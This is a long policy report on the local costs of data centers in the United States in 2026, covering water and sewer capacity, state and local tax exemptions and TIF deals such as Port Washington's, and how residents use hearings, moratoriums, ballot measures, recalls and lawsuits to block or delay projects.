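- A Wisconsin developer's request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to an upgrade costing the developer more than $100 million, in a town with less than 2 million gallons a day to spare. The developer says the water is for fighting fires.

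Lebanon's arrangement leaves more of the risk with the public. A state loan fund is financing the $560 million water supply project. Han and colleagues estimate the value of the data center's share of new water and wastewater capacity at about $270 million, which is separate from what the company has agreed to pay. If the data center closes early, other customers could still be repaying the loan, much as they might for an unused power line.

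Spending more money also can't always increase the water supply. The operator of one Virginia project is expected to pay roughly $300 million for an expansion to 8 million gallons a day, but according to county records, the expansion will limit the water available to neighboring communities and "impair economic and other development opportunities" there. Finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years.

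### Secrecy and disclosure

Residents often can't see the figures they would need to judge a project. When a newspaper requested Google's water use in The Dalles, the city sued to withhold the figures. Google paid for the lawsuit, arguing that they were a trade secret. Tucson signed a nondisclosure agreement at the start of Project Blue. City Manager Tim Thomure later acknowledged that the agreement had left a "communication void", which the city tried to fill by publishing the fact sheet and draft agreement before the council voted.

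Companies usually report only annual totals for water use, often for all their data centers combined. Public records sometimes provide the missing detail, as they did in Fayetteville, but only if someone knows what to ask for. The University of Utah's *‘The Elephant in the Desert’* lists water-use reporting among several recommended policies that the state isn't fully pursuing.

Weld County's requirement to prove a water supply puts some information on record before construction, but it doesn't show how much water a data center uses afterward. Han and colleagues recommend that companies report peak use at each site. Under an annual reporting rule, the Wisconsin data center would appear to use no more water than 77 homes. Limits also need to account for peak use. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, set its cap at 20,000 gallons a day, which protects the system in a heat wave, but Box Elder County's new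 limit of 10 acre-feet a year would let a data center use most of its allowance in a few hot weeks.

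## Whether tax deals pay off for the places that grant them

Local officials often accept the strain on power and water because they expect tax revenue, but many states and towns give up some of that revenue to attract the data centers. Virginia's sales-tax exemption saved data center companies $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026). That is more than three times what Prince William County, one of the state's biggest data center markets, collected from them that year.

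A tax break pays off only if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, which outsiders can rarely know. Whether a particular place benefits also depends on who gives up the tax revenue and who collects the taxes that are still owed.

| Tax break | How it works | Who gives up revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-tax exemption | The company pays no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and often building materials | The state, and usually the cities and counties that share the tax |
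| Property-tax abatement | A local government forgoes part or all of the property tax for a set time | The town, county and schools |
| Tax-increment financing (TIF) | Tax on the added property value pays for pipes, roads and other works that serve the project | Every local body that taxes the property, until the district closes |

A county can lose money through a state sales-tax exemption it never voted on. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies and wants these exemptions ended, estimates that they will cost Georgia's local governments $1.1 billion in 2026, according to a release reprinted by AutoInformed. Oregon's property-tax abatements saved Amazon, Apple, Google's parent company and Meta $616 million between 2016 and 2025.

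### Why exempting servers costs so much

If a factory and a data center in Ohio each buy $1 billion of equipment without paying the state's 5.75% sales tax, Ohio gives up $57.5 million on each purchase. A factory whose machines last 20 years would make that purchase once in that time. Data centers typically replace their equipment every three to five years, so one on a four-year cycle would make it five times, and Ohio would give up $287.5 million.

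Amazon's 2014 tax agreement with Ohio could last through 2055. The state first estimated the cost at $77 million, but Policy Matters Ohio, an advocacy group that opposes the exemptions, told Bloomberg Government that the cost could reach 20 times that (*Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*). Ohio has no limit on how many agreements it can sign or how much revenue it can forgo.

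Several states badly underestimated what their exemptions would cost:

| State | Earlier forecast | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | $1.6 billion in 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million for 2025 | Just over $1 billion in fiscal 2025, and a projected $1.3 billion in 2026 |
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | About $330 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion for fiscal 2026 |

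The Ohio forecast comes from Fortune (2026) and the Texas one from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Bloomberg Government reported the Virginia figures, and Good Jobs First reported the rest. Another 14 states don't disclose what their data center tax breaks cost, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

These sums are the tax that companies didn't pay. They are more than the states lost, because without the tax breaks some of the companies would have built elsewhere and paid those states nothing.

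### How many data centers would have come anyway

Some defenders of the exemption say it isn't a subsidy. States usually exempt equipment that businesses use to produce something, because otherwise the tax ends up in the product's price and customers pay sales tax on top of it. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that exempting servers is the same treatment. Exempting business equipment is a reasonable way to design a sales tax, but Ohio's program is narrower than that. A company there has to invest at least $100 million over three years and apply to a state board, so a dentist who buys a server still pays the tax.

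The most detailed study of a single state is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the legislature's audit agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. It attributed about 74,000 jobs to the industry, mostly in construction. The agency had earlier estimated that 90% of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to Virginia without the tax exemption. Even so, the state got back only 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up.

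The return is so low partly because property tax, the largest payment most data centers make, goes to counties. Virginia's exemption can therefore be a good deal for Prince William County even if it is a poor one for the state budget.

Supporters of Ohio's tax exemption give a lower estimate of how many projects depend on it. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation predicted that ending the exemption would cut data center investment and job creation by about a third, which implies that about two thirds of both would come anyway. The foundation still expected ending it to reduce the state's total fiscal inflows by about $500 million, because Ohio would lose the other taxes that the missing projects would have generated.

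Ohio's 19 active tax-exemption agreements were worth about $549 million when the state signed them, and the companies promised 496 jobs, or $1.1 million per job. If only a third of those jobs depended on the exemption, Ohio paid $3.3 million for each job it gained. These figures leave out construction workers and the electricians and plumbers who service the buildings, but they also rely on the original cost estimates, which have proved much too low.

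Gargano and Giacoletti (2025) found that incentives move data center investment between states without a matching gain in local technology jobs. A state's exemption can therefore attract data centers even though the country as a whole gains little from the competition.

Research described in Site Selection, a magazine for companies choosing locations, suggests that incentives may not even affect where the biggest data centers are built. Incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale campuses, and companies choose those sites for their power, land and fiber. The figure is about 62% for data centers that rent space to other companies, though those centers bring smaller local benefits. The 2% figure probably leaves out much of the tax saved on servers, since Ohio's exemption alone is worth 5.75% of their price.

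These findings conflict less than they appear to. Once a company has found several sites with enough power, it might choose among them based on a small tax saving. About three dozen states offer an exemption, so a state that ended its own could lose projects to the others. If every state ended its exemption, however, the same projects would still be built somewhere.

### A worked example from Port Washington, Wisconsin

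Vantage Data Centers is building a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle on former farmland near Port Washington, a small city north of Milwaukee. The city created a TIF district for it in November 2025. The City of Port Washington's *Tax Incremental District No. 5 Project Plan* (2025), drafted that October, gives enough detail to estimate what the deal might cost.

Vantage pays up front for about $175 million of water and sewer works and a $91 million electrical substation. The city then repays Vantage, with 7% interest, from the tax on the company's new buildings.

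| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tax on the added value over 20 years | $541.5 million |
| Payments to Vantage | $455.4 million, including $187.5 million of interest |
| Tax still collected each year while the district is open | About $1.7 million, of which the city gets $650,000 |
| Additional yearly tax once the district closes, expected in 2045 | $30.7 million |
| Permanent jobs | About 330 at Vantage, or more than 1,000 with Oracle's |
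| Payments per permanent job | $1.4 million, or $455,000 with Oracle's |

The $650,000 figure comes from The Daily Reporter (2025). The lower job count comes from an early City of Port Washington fact sheet, and the higher one from the city's *Fact sheet* (2025) of December 2.

If Vantage would have gone elsewhere, the deal costs local taxpayers little. The bare land would have brought in about $140,000 a year at the same tax rate, so even the $1.7 million is much more. Over 20 years, the city, county, schools and technical college would collect roughly $115 million more than they would have without the campus, before paying for any extra services.

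If Vantage would have come without the tax deal and paid for the works itself, those public bodies give up the full $455.4 million. Nearly half of that would have gone to the school district or let it tax other property owners less.

On these figures, the deal breaks even over 20 years only if there was at least an 80% chance that Vantage would have left without it. Over 30 years, the chance needs to be only about 50%, because the public bodies would collect the full tax for longer. (This ignores the value of the jobs and the pipes, and also the fact that money in 2045 is worth less than money today.)

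The city found that the project depended on the district, citing the other sites Vantage was considering. But that finding would also hold if the project merely "would not occur in the manner, at the values, or within the timeframe" the city wanted, a much easier test to meet. Without interest, the payments come to about 1.8% of the $15 billion, so they were probably decisive only if another site was almost as good. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the developer agreed to fund its own water and sewer works.

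The city can fairly say that Vantage carries the financial risk, because payments come only from the tax the project generates. If the buildings are worth less than expected, Vantage waits longer to be paid or loses money.

Two of the city's other claims need qualifying. The city promises in its fact sheet that Vantage will pay for all the power infrastructure at no cost to other consumers. Electricity customers may be protected, but the TIF district repays Vantage for the substation out of property tax. The city also expects the new pipes and treatment works to benefit all water customers, but elsewhere in the plan it says that no improvement will benefit property outside the district.

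The city's figures suggest that other customers will benefit from the $175 million of water and sewer works. Vantage is supposed to use at most 22,000 gallons of water on its peak day, about as much as 70 homes, which does not seem to require works on that scale. Some of the capacity may be for firefighting or later buildings. But if much of it will serve the rest of the city, part of the $455.4 million is paying for infrastructure that residents would have needed eventually.

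The plan also values the finished project at $2.11 billion, about a seventh of the $15 billion investment. The valuation includes buildings and cooling plants but not computers, which provide nearly half of Prince William County's data center revenue.

### The Port Washington vote and the lawsuits

Officials supported the campus because the city needed the money. Residential taxpayers already covered 80% of the city's budget, and officials warned that without significant growth they would have to cut services. The state legislature had helped by exempting data center districts from Wisconsin's usual rule that TIF districts can hold no more than 12% of a city's property value.

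A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected more than 1,000 signatures for an ordinance requiring voters to approve any future TIF district with a base value or project costs of more than $10 million. The ordinance could not undo the Vantage district, which the council had already created.

In January 2026 the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and other business groups sued to keep the ordinance off the ballot. The association said the ordinance would conflict with state law and set a "dangerous precedent". City officials said they "largely agree" but had no choice about holding the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year*. In February Judge Adam Gerol let the vote go ahead, saying "People have a right to vote," and left the question of whether the ordinance was legal for later, according to Ozaukee Press' *Judge refuses to block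 Port TIF referendum*.

On April 7, voters approved it by 2,710 to 1,371, or 66.4%, with turnout of nearly 51% (Civic Media, *Data Center Backlash*, 2026). The surrounding county has voted Republican for more than 20 years (Krawczyk, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, 2026).

Great Lakes Neighbors United was less successful when it sued to void the Vantage district itself, arguing that the project didn't need a public subsidy. Gerol dismissed the case in September. The city responded that "there is no money from taxpayers other than Vantage" in the district (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*). That is true, but it doesn't answer the residents' complaint that Vantage should have paid its taxes to the public like everyone else.

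On October 19 Gerol also dismissed the business groups' lawsuit, so the ordinance stands unless a higher court overturns it. Christine Le Jeune of Great Lakes Neighbors United called the ruling "a win for every voter in Port Washington", but regretted that residents had to raise thousands of dollars to defend the vote in court. The business groups responded that TIF already involves public hearings and a review board, and that investment "will go elsewhere" (Schulz 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*).

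Their concern about housing and smaller businesses is reasonable. Voters adopted the ordinance because of a data center, but the Vantage district's costs are about 46 times the $10 million threshold, so the ordinance could also delay a project as small as an apartment building. Badger Institute's *Process and uncertainty likely to scare off developers* quotes a professor who calls TIF "the only tool in the toolbox" for attracting large projects. A similar ballot measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, set its threshold at $450 million, which would exempt ordinary developments.

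The residents won another case in December. A judge ruled that Port Washington had failed to respond properly to a records request about the data center and awarded damages to the neighbor who had sued over delays and omissions, according to Gaul (2026), in *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validate their*.

In Fort Worth, Texas, a city councilor withdrew a motion for a data center tax break after public comment. That was much quicker than a petition and two lawsuits, but it gives residents less lasting protection because the council can take up the motion again. Port Washington's officials have to get voters' approval for every large district.

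### Counties that depend on data center revenue

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the strongest evidence that tax deals can pay off. The 2024 legislative audit found that data centers supplied 31% of the county's revenue, and they need few schools or other services. New Albany, Ohio, collected $10 million in one year from a special assessment on its data centers, and the money helped fund a larger police station and a playground.

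Much of northern Virginia's tax revenue from data centers comes from servers, which lose value fast. Suppose a county assesses new servers at 50% of their price, and ten percentage points less each year until the share reaches 10%. If companies there own servers that cost $1 billion and replace a fifth of them every year, the county collects about $12.5 million a year at Prince William's rate of $4.15 per $100. If the companies then buy no new servers for four years, revenue falls to about $4.2 million, even if every data center stays open.

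The county would still have to pay its teachers and police, so it would have to cut services or raise taxes on homeowners. It can reduce this risk by spending the money on one-time projects or saving some of it, rather than using it all for salaries or a lower tax rate. New Albany's development director says the city's economy is now diverse enough to cope if the AI boom ends. A rural county with one campus would find that harder.

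### States that cut or paused exemptions in 2026

Several states changed their tax breaks in 2026, though few ended them outright:

| State | Change |
|---|---|
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers on July 1 |
| Arizona | Paused its exemption through June 2029 |
| Illinois | Paused incentives from July 1 |
| Ohio | Stopped considering new applications after June 1 |
| Maine | Barred data centers that open from August 1 from some incentives, including an exemption for business equipment |
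| Nebraska | Repealed an exemption for equipment made there and used in data centers elsewhere |
| Virginia | Kept its exemption but added a tax on data centers' electricity use |

Washington passed a law to end some data center tax incentives (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*), Arizona and Illinois paused theirs (MultiState), and Maine and Nebraska made changes to theirs (Thomson Reuters). Bills to scale back the subsidies failed in 17 other states, according to CBPP, a left-leaning think tank. Michigan legislators have proposed repealing exemptions that the state adopted only in 2024, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott wants a repeal in 2027.

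A dispute over Virginia's tax exemption for data centers nearly shut down the state government. Senate Democrats wanted to end the exemption before it expires in 2035, while the House wanted to keep it. The budget they passed on June 22 instead charges data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which should raise $600 million a year, a little over a third of what the exemption cost in 2025. Senator Louise Lucas told WTOP (2026) that this made data centers "pay their fair share". A data center with a 100-megawatt connection, using half of it on average, would pay about $4.8 million a year.

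The tax lasts only for the two-year budget, WHRO (2026) reported, so the legislature will soon have to replace $1.2 billion or repeat the debate. Senators have already promised to keep trying to repeal the exemption, according to *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026).

In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine vetoed a repeal of the data center tax exemption in 2025, saying the state had to compete for jobs and investment. In May 2026, after estimates of their cost jumped, he paused new exemptions while a legislative committee studied the industry. DeWine still considers the roughly $37 billion invested in 2024 and 2025 worthwhile. Fortune reported that business groups and labor unions warned that even a pause could send projects to other states.

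That warning is more persuasive when one state acts alone. If Ohio, Illinois and Arizona all pause at once, a developer has fewer places to seek a better offer, though most states still have an exemption.

Ohio's pause also leaves in place the agreements the state has already signed, which let companies keep buying servers tax-free for decades. Under Washington's law, by contrast, data centers now have to pay sales tax when they replace old servers.

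## How residents block or delay projects

Residents of Port Washington won a say over future tax districts but couldn't undo the one their council had already created. Most tools residents use against data centers likewise work best before officials approve a project, and they get weaker with each contract a city signs and each permit it issues.

A dispute usually begins with records requests and crowded hearings. Residents then ask officials to refuse the project or to pause all data centers. If officials approve it anyway, residents turn to ballot measures, elections and the courts.

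| Tactic | Where the power comes from | How developers usually respond |
|---|---|---|
| Records requests and packed hearings | Open-records and open-meetings laws; zoning laws that require notice and a hearing | Claim trade secrets, or ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements |
| Refusing a rezoning | A council's or county board's authority over land use | Sue, or apply somewhere else |
| Moratorium or ban | The same authority over land use, plus the power to protect public health and safety | Apply before it starts, or ask for an exemption |
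| Ballot measure | Initiative and referendum rights in state law or a city charter | Challenge the petition or the measure in court |
| Voting out or recalling officials | Regular elections; recall laws, in places that have them | Hold new officials to agreements the old ones signed |
| Lawsuit over procedure | Courts' power to void a decision that broke the rules | Ask officials to vote again, properly this time |
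| Objection to a utility commission | The commission's power over rates and, in many states, new plants and lines | Negotiate a settlement with the utility and other parties |

### Records requests and packed hearings

A records request can turn up documents that change a dispute, such as the letter about unbilled water in Fayetteville, Georgia, but it can also take too long to matter. The Port Washington neighbor who sued over the city's handling of a request won in December 2026, more than a year after the city created the tax district.

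Residents have no vote at hearings, but they can speak and sometimes get what they want, as they did in Charlotte, North Carolina. Thomae (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* that the local branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation knocked on doors near a data center that American Tower Corporation was building and found that many residents hadn't heard of it. The group also launched a petition and held press conferences and demonstrations with other community groups. On June 8, a crowd in favor of a data center moratorium packed the room, and the city council unanimously passed one for 150 days.

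The city council of Independence, Missouri, voted 5–2 in March to give more than $6 billion in tax breaks to Nebius, a company that builds AI data centers, despite what KBIA (2026) described as "massive public outcry". An opposition group on Facebook has more than 117,000 members, nearly the population of Independence, though many presumably live elsewhere.

Voters in Festus, Missouri, ousted councilmen in April during a fight over a data center. In early March, Mayor Sam Richards had said he believed the project's opponents were a vocal minority, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. The election showed that he was wrong about the people who voted, though officials can reasonably doubt that the people at a hearing represent everyone else.

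### Refusing a rezoning

Many of the largest projects are planned for farmland, which a council or county board usually has to rezone first. Officials have wide discretion over that decision, and a refusal stops the project at that site without a new law. In May, Hanover County, Virginia, refused by a single vote to rezone land for a 430-acre campus.

This power exists only if the land needs rezoning. If the rules already allow data centers, officials generally have to approve one that meets the requirements. In places without zoning, there may be few approvals they can withhold. Voters in Adams County, Ohio, addressed that problem on November 3 by passing two measures that introduced zoning in unincorporated areas.

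In some states, voters can overturn a rezoning their council approved. The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote and filed 1,529 on March 20, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters rejected all four rezonings in November.

Developers can sue over a refusal, as Related Digital did in Saline Township, Michigan, where the board gave in within weeks. More often they can look for another site. Companies quietly seek permits in several places at once because they expect some to fail, according to *No Buildout for Billionaires*, Local Progress' guide for local officials. Tucson's vote against Project Blue saved a lot of water, but the developer went ahead just outside the city.

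### Moratoriums and bans

A moratorium stops a local government from accepting or approving applications for a set time, usually so it can write rules for data centers. Courts are more likely to accept a short pause with a clear purpose than an open-ended one. A ban permanently removes data centers from the permitted uses. This carries more legal risk if a developer has already applied, as the $300 million lawsuit against Monroe Township, New Jersey, shows.

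Dozens of local governments in North Carolina passed moratoriums in the first half of 2026. The state had at least 93 data centers operating, some more than a decade old, and companies had announced more than 20 new projects since the start of 2025. Officials in several places told Thomae that their planning rules weren't written for modern data centers.

Charlotte's moratorium may not stop the project that prompted the campaign. WSOC TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported a warning that stopping projects "already in the pipeline" could lead to legal costs for taxpayers. North Carolina law generally exempts projects that already have a building permit from moratoriums, so a developer who expects one has a good reason to apply quickly.

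Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much the length of a moratorium can matter to a divided council. The city has become a center of AI construction because of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In early October, a meeting about a pause led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall, as Gainor and Reiss (2026) reported in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*. On October 20, an 18-month moratorium failed in a 6–6 tie. The council then passed a 135-day pause 7–5, so at least one member who didn't support the longer pause supported the shorter one. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) gives the length of the failed proposal as one year.

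If the 135 days began with the vote, they end in early March 2027. The council discussed data center rules again on November 9 but didn't vote on any (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

A short moratorium may end before the new rules are ready. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August. On November 9, with about a month left, its council debated the proposed zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission. Edmond, Oklahoma, faced the same problem and voted 5–0 that night to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027. Until then, the city won't accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers. Lochbuie's five-year moratorium avoids the need for extensions, but it is harder to defend as the time needed to write rules.

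In Boise, Idaho, Mayor Lauren McLean proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 6, and the council approved it four days later with immediate effect. The city had no applications for data centers of that size, so developers had little to sue over.

Other large cities passed pauses around the same time. San Diego's council voted unanimously for one on October 27, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). San Jose followed in mid-November, as Menconi (2026) reported in *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*. Salt Lake City passed a 180-day pause in response to a single proposal on its west side, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments*.

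The voting rules can also defeat a moratorium. In May, Pulaski County, Arkansas's most populous county, appeared to pass a yearlong pause with the 10 votes it needed. The county clerk then found that she had miscounted and only eight members had voted for it, as Vrbin (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium in Arkansas’ most populous county didn’t pass, review finds*. Eight is a majority of the 15-member body. But supporters had proposed an emergency ordinance, which needs two thirds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County’s Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026).

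### Getting a measure onto the ballot

Residents can use two kinds of petition. An initiative proposes a new law, while a referendum lets voters accept or overturn one that officials have passed. A council can also put a question on the ballot without a petition.

The council in Monterey Park, California, did that after an uproar over a proposed data center. On June 2 the city of 60,000 voted on a permanent ban. Early returns showed 86% in favor (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*), and the final figure was about 90%. The developer had already abandoned the proposal, so the ban was unlikely to cost the city much.

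The Monterey Park measure aimed partly to prevent increases in electricity rates. A ban in one small city can do little to prevent them, because rates depend on demand and spending across a much larger area. The ban can do more to protect the city's air and drinking water, which was another of the measure's aims.

Many petitions never reach voters:

- In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of an annexation and rezoning collected about 2,800 signatures and needed about 5,000.
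- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the properties.
- In Independence, the city said its charter didn't allow a referendum on the Nebius tax breaks. Residents sued, and a judge ruled against them on March 25, about three weeks after they had filed the petition.
- In Mason, Michigan, residents wanted to overturn data center rules that they considered too weak. The council repealed the rules itself, 4–2, which avoided a vote and left it free to pass them again.

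These disputes can become technical. In Marana, the group that had submitted the petition signatures asked to withdraw them, and the clerk refused. A second residents' group then sued to have the petitions accepted, while a company connected to Beale Infrastructure, the developer of Project Blue, sued to have the withdrawal accepted.

A petition can also succeed but come too late to keep construction from starting. Work on a $6.6 billion data center in Clarksville, Arkansas, began early in 2026, and one resident, Karen Fawley, watched crews clear a wooded hillside in January (Platt, 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*). The council didn't approve the bonds to finance the project until July. Opponents then gathered 425 signatures for a referendum on each of two bond ordinances, but by the vote, the data center had been under construction for most of a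 year.

### What 46 wins out of 47 show

By November 4, Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centers in 2026, and 46 of them ended in tighter limits or a defeat for a proposal that favored data centers. The count comes from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan elections reference site, and McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, still had it at 46 of 47 on November 13. Voters decided 41 of the 47 on November 3:

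| Measures on November 3 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding questions | 9 | Went against data centers |
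| Rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio | 4 | Rejected |
| Other proposals that would have helped a data center | 2 | Rejected |
| Tighter review of large projects in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

The figures are from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and four concerned a single project in Wilmington. The record would still be 28 to 1 if the non-binding measures were excluded and the Wilmington measures were counted as one.

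Votes on data centers tend to happen where many residents already oppose them, because most measures reach the ballot through citizen petitions. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that 31 of the 38 measures in Ballotpedia's September count began that way. Residents are unlikely to spend months collecting signatures in a town where most people are happy with a data center. Even a measure counted as favoring data centers can come from opponents. In Wilmington, opponents gathered the signatures for a measure on which a yes vote would have helped the developer.

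The count of 47 also leaves out places that quietly approve a data center without a ballot measure. In one Maine town that had lost its paper mill, local officials unanimously approved a data center on the mill site, and nobody spoke for or against it at the vote, according to MultiState.

The petition process doesn't fully explain these results, because voters also went against data centers on every measure that officials had put on the ballot by then. In Boulder City, Nevada, for example, officials asked voters to allow data centers on a particular area of land, and voters refused. The one exception, in Harwood, was a citizen initiative. Local officials can misjudge their voters, though some probably put measures on the ballot because people are already angry.

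The count is good evidence that residents who organize enough to force a vote nearly always win it, but poor evidence of how a typical American town would vote. Polls are a better guide to that, and they show 50 to 75% opposition to a nearby data center, well below 46 out of 47.

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings for many kinds of large projects. The measure wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar Applied Digital data center, which the city had already cleared the way for. The result is therefore weaker evidence of local views on data centers than the headlines suggested. Mayor Blake Hankey said the reviews would be a financial burden for a small city, Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Residents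 who had pushed for the measure blamed its defeat on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

On December 1, Clarksville's voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for the data center there (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Ballotpedia counts the two bond ordinances as separate measures, which would bring the record to 46 of 49. In both Harwood and Clarksville, a project was already going ahead and the vote couldn't directly stop it. That may have made opposition seem pointless, but two towns are too few to be sure, and Port Washington voted for limits in a similar situation.

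Hollis, Maine, will vote December 8 on whether to pause data centers for 180 days. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote December 15 on whether to ban those that need 25 megawatts or more, after Stark Power planned one there.

### Voting out officials in Festus and Independence

On March 30, the city council in Festus, Missouri, approved an agreement for a $6 billion data center that the developer CRG, part of the construction firm Clayco, wanted to build on about 360 acres. The vote was 6–2, according to an AI-written summary from Particle.news, *Festus Voters Oust Four Council Members Over $6 Billion AI Data Center*. On April 7, voters removed all four incumbents who were up for reelection, half of the eight-member council, Tomich (2026) reported in *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*. None of the four got more than 35% of the vote.

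The approval stood anyway. A development agreement is a contract, and a new council that breaks it could owe the developer damages. Opponents then tried to recall the mayor and three of the remaining council members, and the county clerk certified their petitions in late May.

On June 8 the Festus City Council voted 4–3 against putting each recall on the August ballot. City Attorney Brian Malone had advised that the council could decide whether the petitions were valid, and that the petitions lacked grounds such as unlawful actions or incompetence. He also said council members could vote on their own recalls. Council member Michael Cook abstained from the vote on his, and the mayor broke the tie in Cook's favor (Neisler, 2026, *Festus City Council Votes Thumbs Down*).

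Officials look bad when they decide whether voters may remove them. But Malone may have read the law correctly, because some recall laws require misconduct, not just an unpopular vote. A judge dismissed a lawsuit over the recalls on August 31, as Carbery reported in *Festus council recall suit dismissed*.

Opponents couldn't easily get a moratorium from the council either. In August, Richards had no plans to put one on the agenda (Carbery, *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium*). But CRG hadn't begun to use its approval by June, when city officials said the company had yet to submit plans or apply for permits (Carbery, *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project*). It isn't clear whether the opposition caused the delay.

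Independence voters had more success with a recall. In a special election reported in early September, 68% voted to remove council member John Perkins, who had supported the Nebius tax breaks and argued that disagreement over one issue shouldn't be enough to unseat him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member*. In April, voters had defeated two other council members who supported the tax breaks, one running for reelection and the other for mayor. Three of the five members who voted for the tax breaks had now lost an election over them, but the elections did not cancel the tax breaks.

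Removing officials mostly affects later projects, since council members elsewhere can see what happened in Festus. It also takes time. In Box Elder County, Utah, a commissioner who lost the June primary was still in office when the county adopted its permanent data center rules in December.

### Lawsuits over procedure

Courts rarely decide whether a data center is a good idea, but they can void an approval if officials broke the rules. Residents often claim that the public notice was too short or vague, that officials met in secret, or that they engaged in "spot zoning," which means giving one property special treatment that doesn't fit its surroundings.

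Festus opponents made all of these arguments in a suit against the rezoning and the agreement, according to another AI-written summary, Particle.news' *Festus Voters Oust Four Council Members Over $6 Billion Data Center Deal*. They also alleged violations of Missouri's open-records law.

A procedural win often leads only to a new vote. If nothing else has changed, officials can publish a proper notice, hold another hearing and approve the same project. A new vote would matter more in Festus, because four of the members who approved the agreement are gone. But the 4–3 votes on the recalls suggest that opponents might still lack a majority.

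These suits are expensive and have short deadlines, and residents may have to show that the project harms them in particular. A judge kept Kathryn Haushalter out of the Saline Township case although she lives near the site. But even a lawsuit that fails can help residents, because lenders and tenants may hesitate while a court could still void the approval. This is the main reason developers complain that opponents sue to delay projects rather than to win.

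### Objections to utility commissions

Residents can also object when a utility asks its state commission to approve a rate, a power plant or a transmission line. Anyone can usually send a comment. A group that joins the case as a formal party can question witnesses and submit its own evidence, though it will probably need a lawyer and an expert.

Official consumer advocates have the most experience with these disputes. In the AEP Ohio case, for example, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel helped secure minimum payments from data centers.

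That case also shows that a commission is unlikely to refuse data centers outright, since it changed the terms on which they connect but didn't turn any away. A commission could delay a particular project by rejecting a power line it needs, though the developer might then generate its own power. For residents worried about bills, a commission is much more useful than a zoning hearing, but it offers little to those who object to noise or the loss of farmland. In Utah, residents found a similar opportunity in the state's water-rights process.

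### Maine, New York and Texas

A state moratorium can keep a developer from moving to the next county, but governors and legislators also have to consider the towns that want the tax revenue.

Maine's legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have paused data center construction until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills agreed that a moratorium would be "appropriate given the impacts of massive data centers in other states" but vetoed the bill, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. When the mill closed in 2023, its town of fewer than 5,000 people lost hundreds of jobs and over $1 million in tax revenue, according to MultiState.

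The veto left the decision to individual towns. On November 3, voters in three Maine towns approved six-month moratoriums, and a fourth town passed a partial ban.

New York's legislature passed a moratorium on large new data centers in June, with support from Food & Water Watch. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, described it as potentially the country's first statewide moratorium, though it still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. On July 14 Hochul issued an order that covers data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The order includes every hyperscale campus but leaves out many ordinary data centers, and a developer might try to stay just below the threshold. A governor can also withdraw an order more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

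On August 10, Texas began a pause that will last until an audit of its power grid is finished, whereas most local moratoriums end on a fixed date. The audit will address only some of residents' complaints, because it won't show whether a town has enough water.

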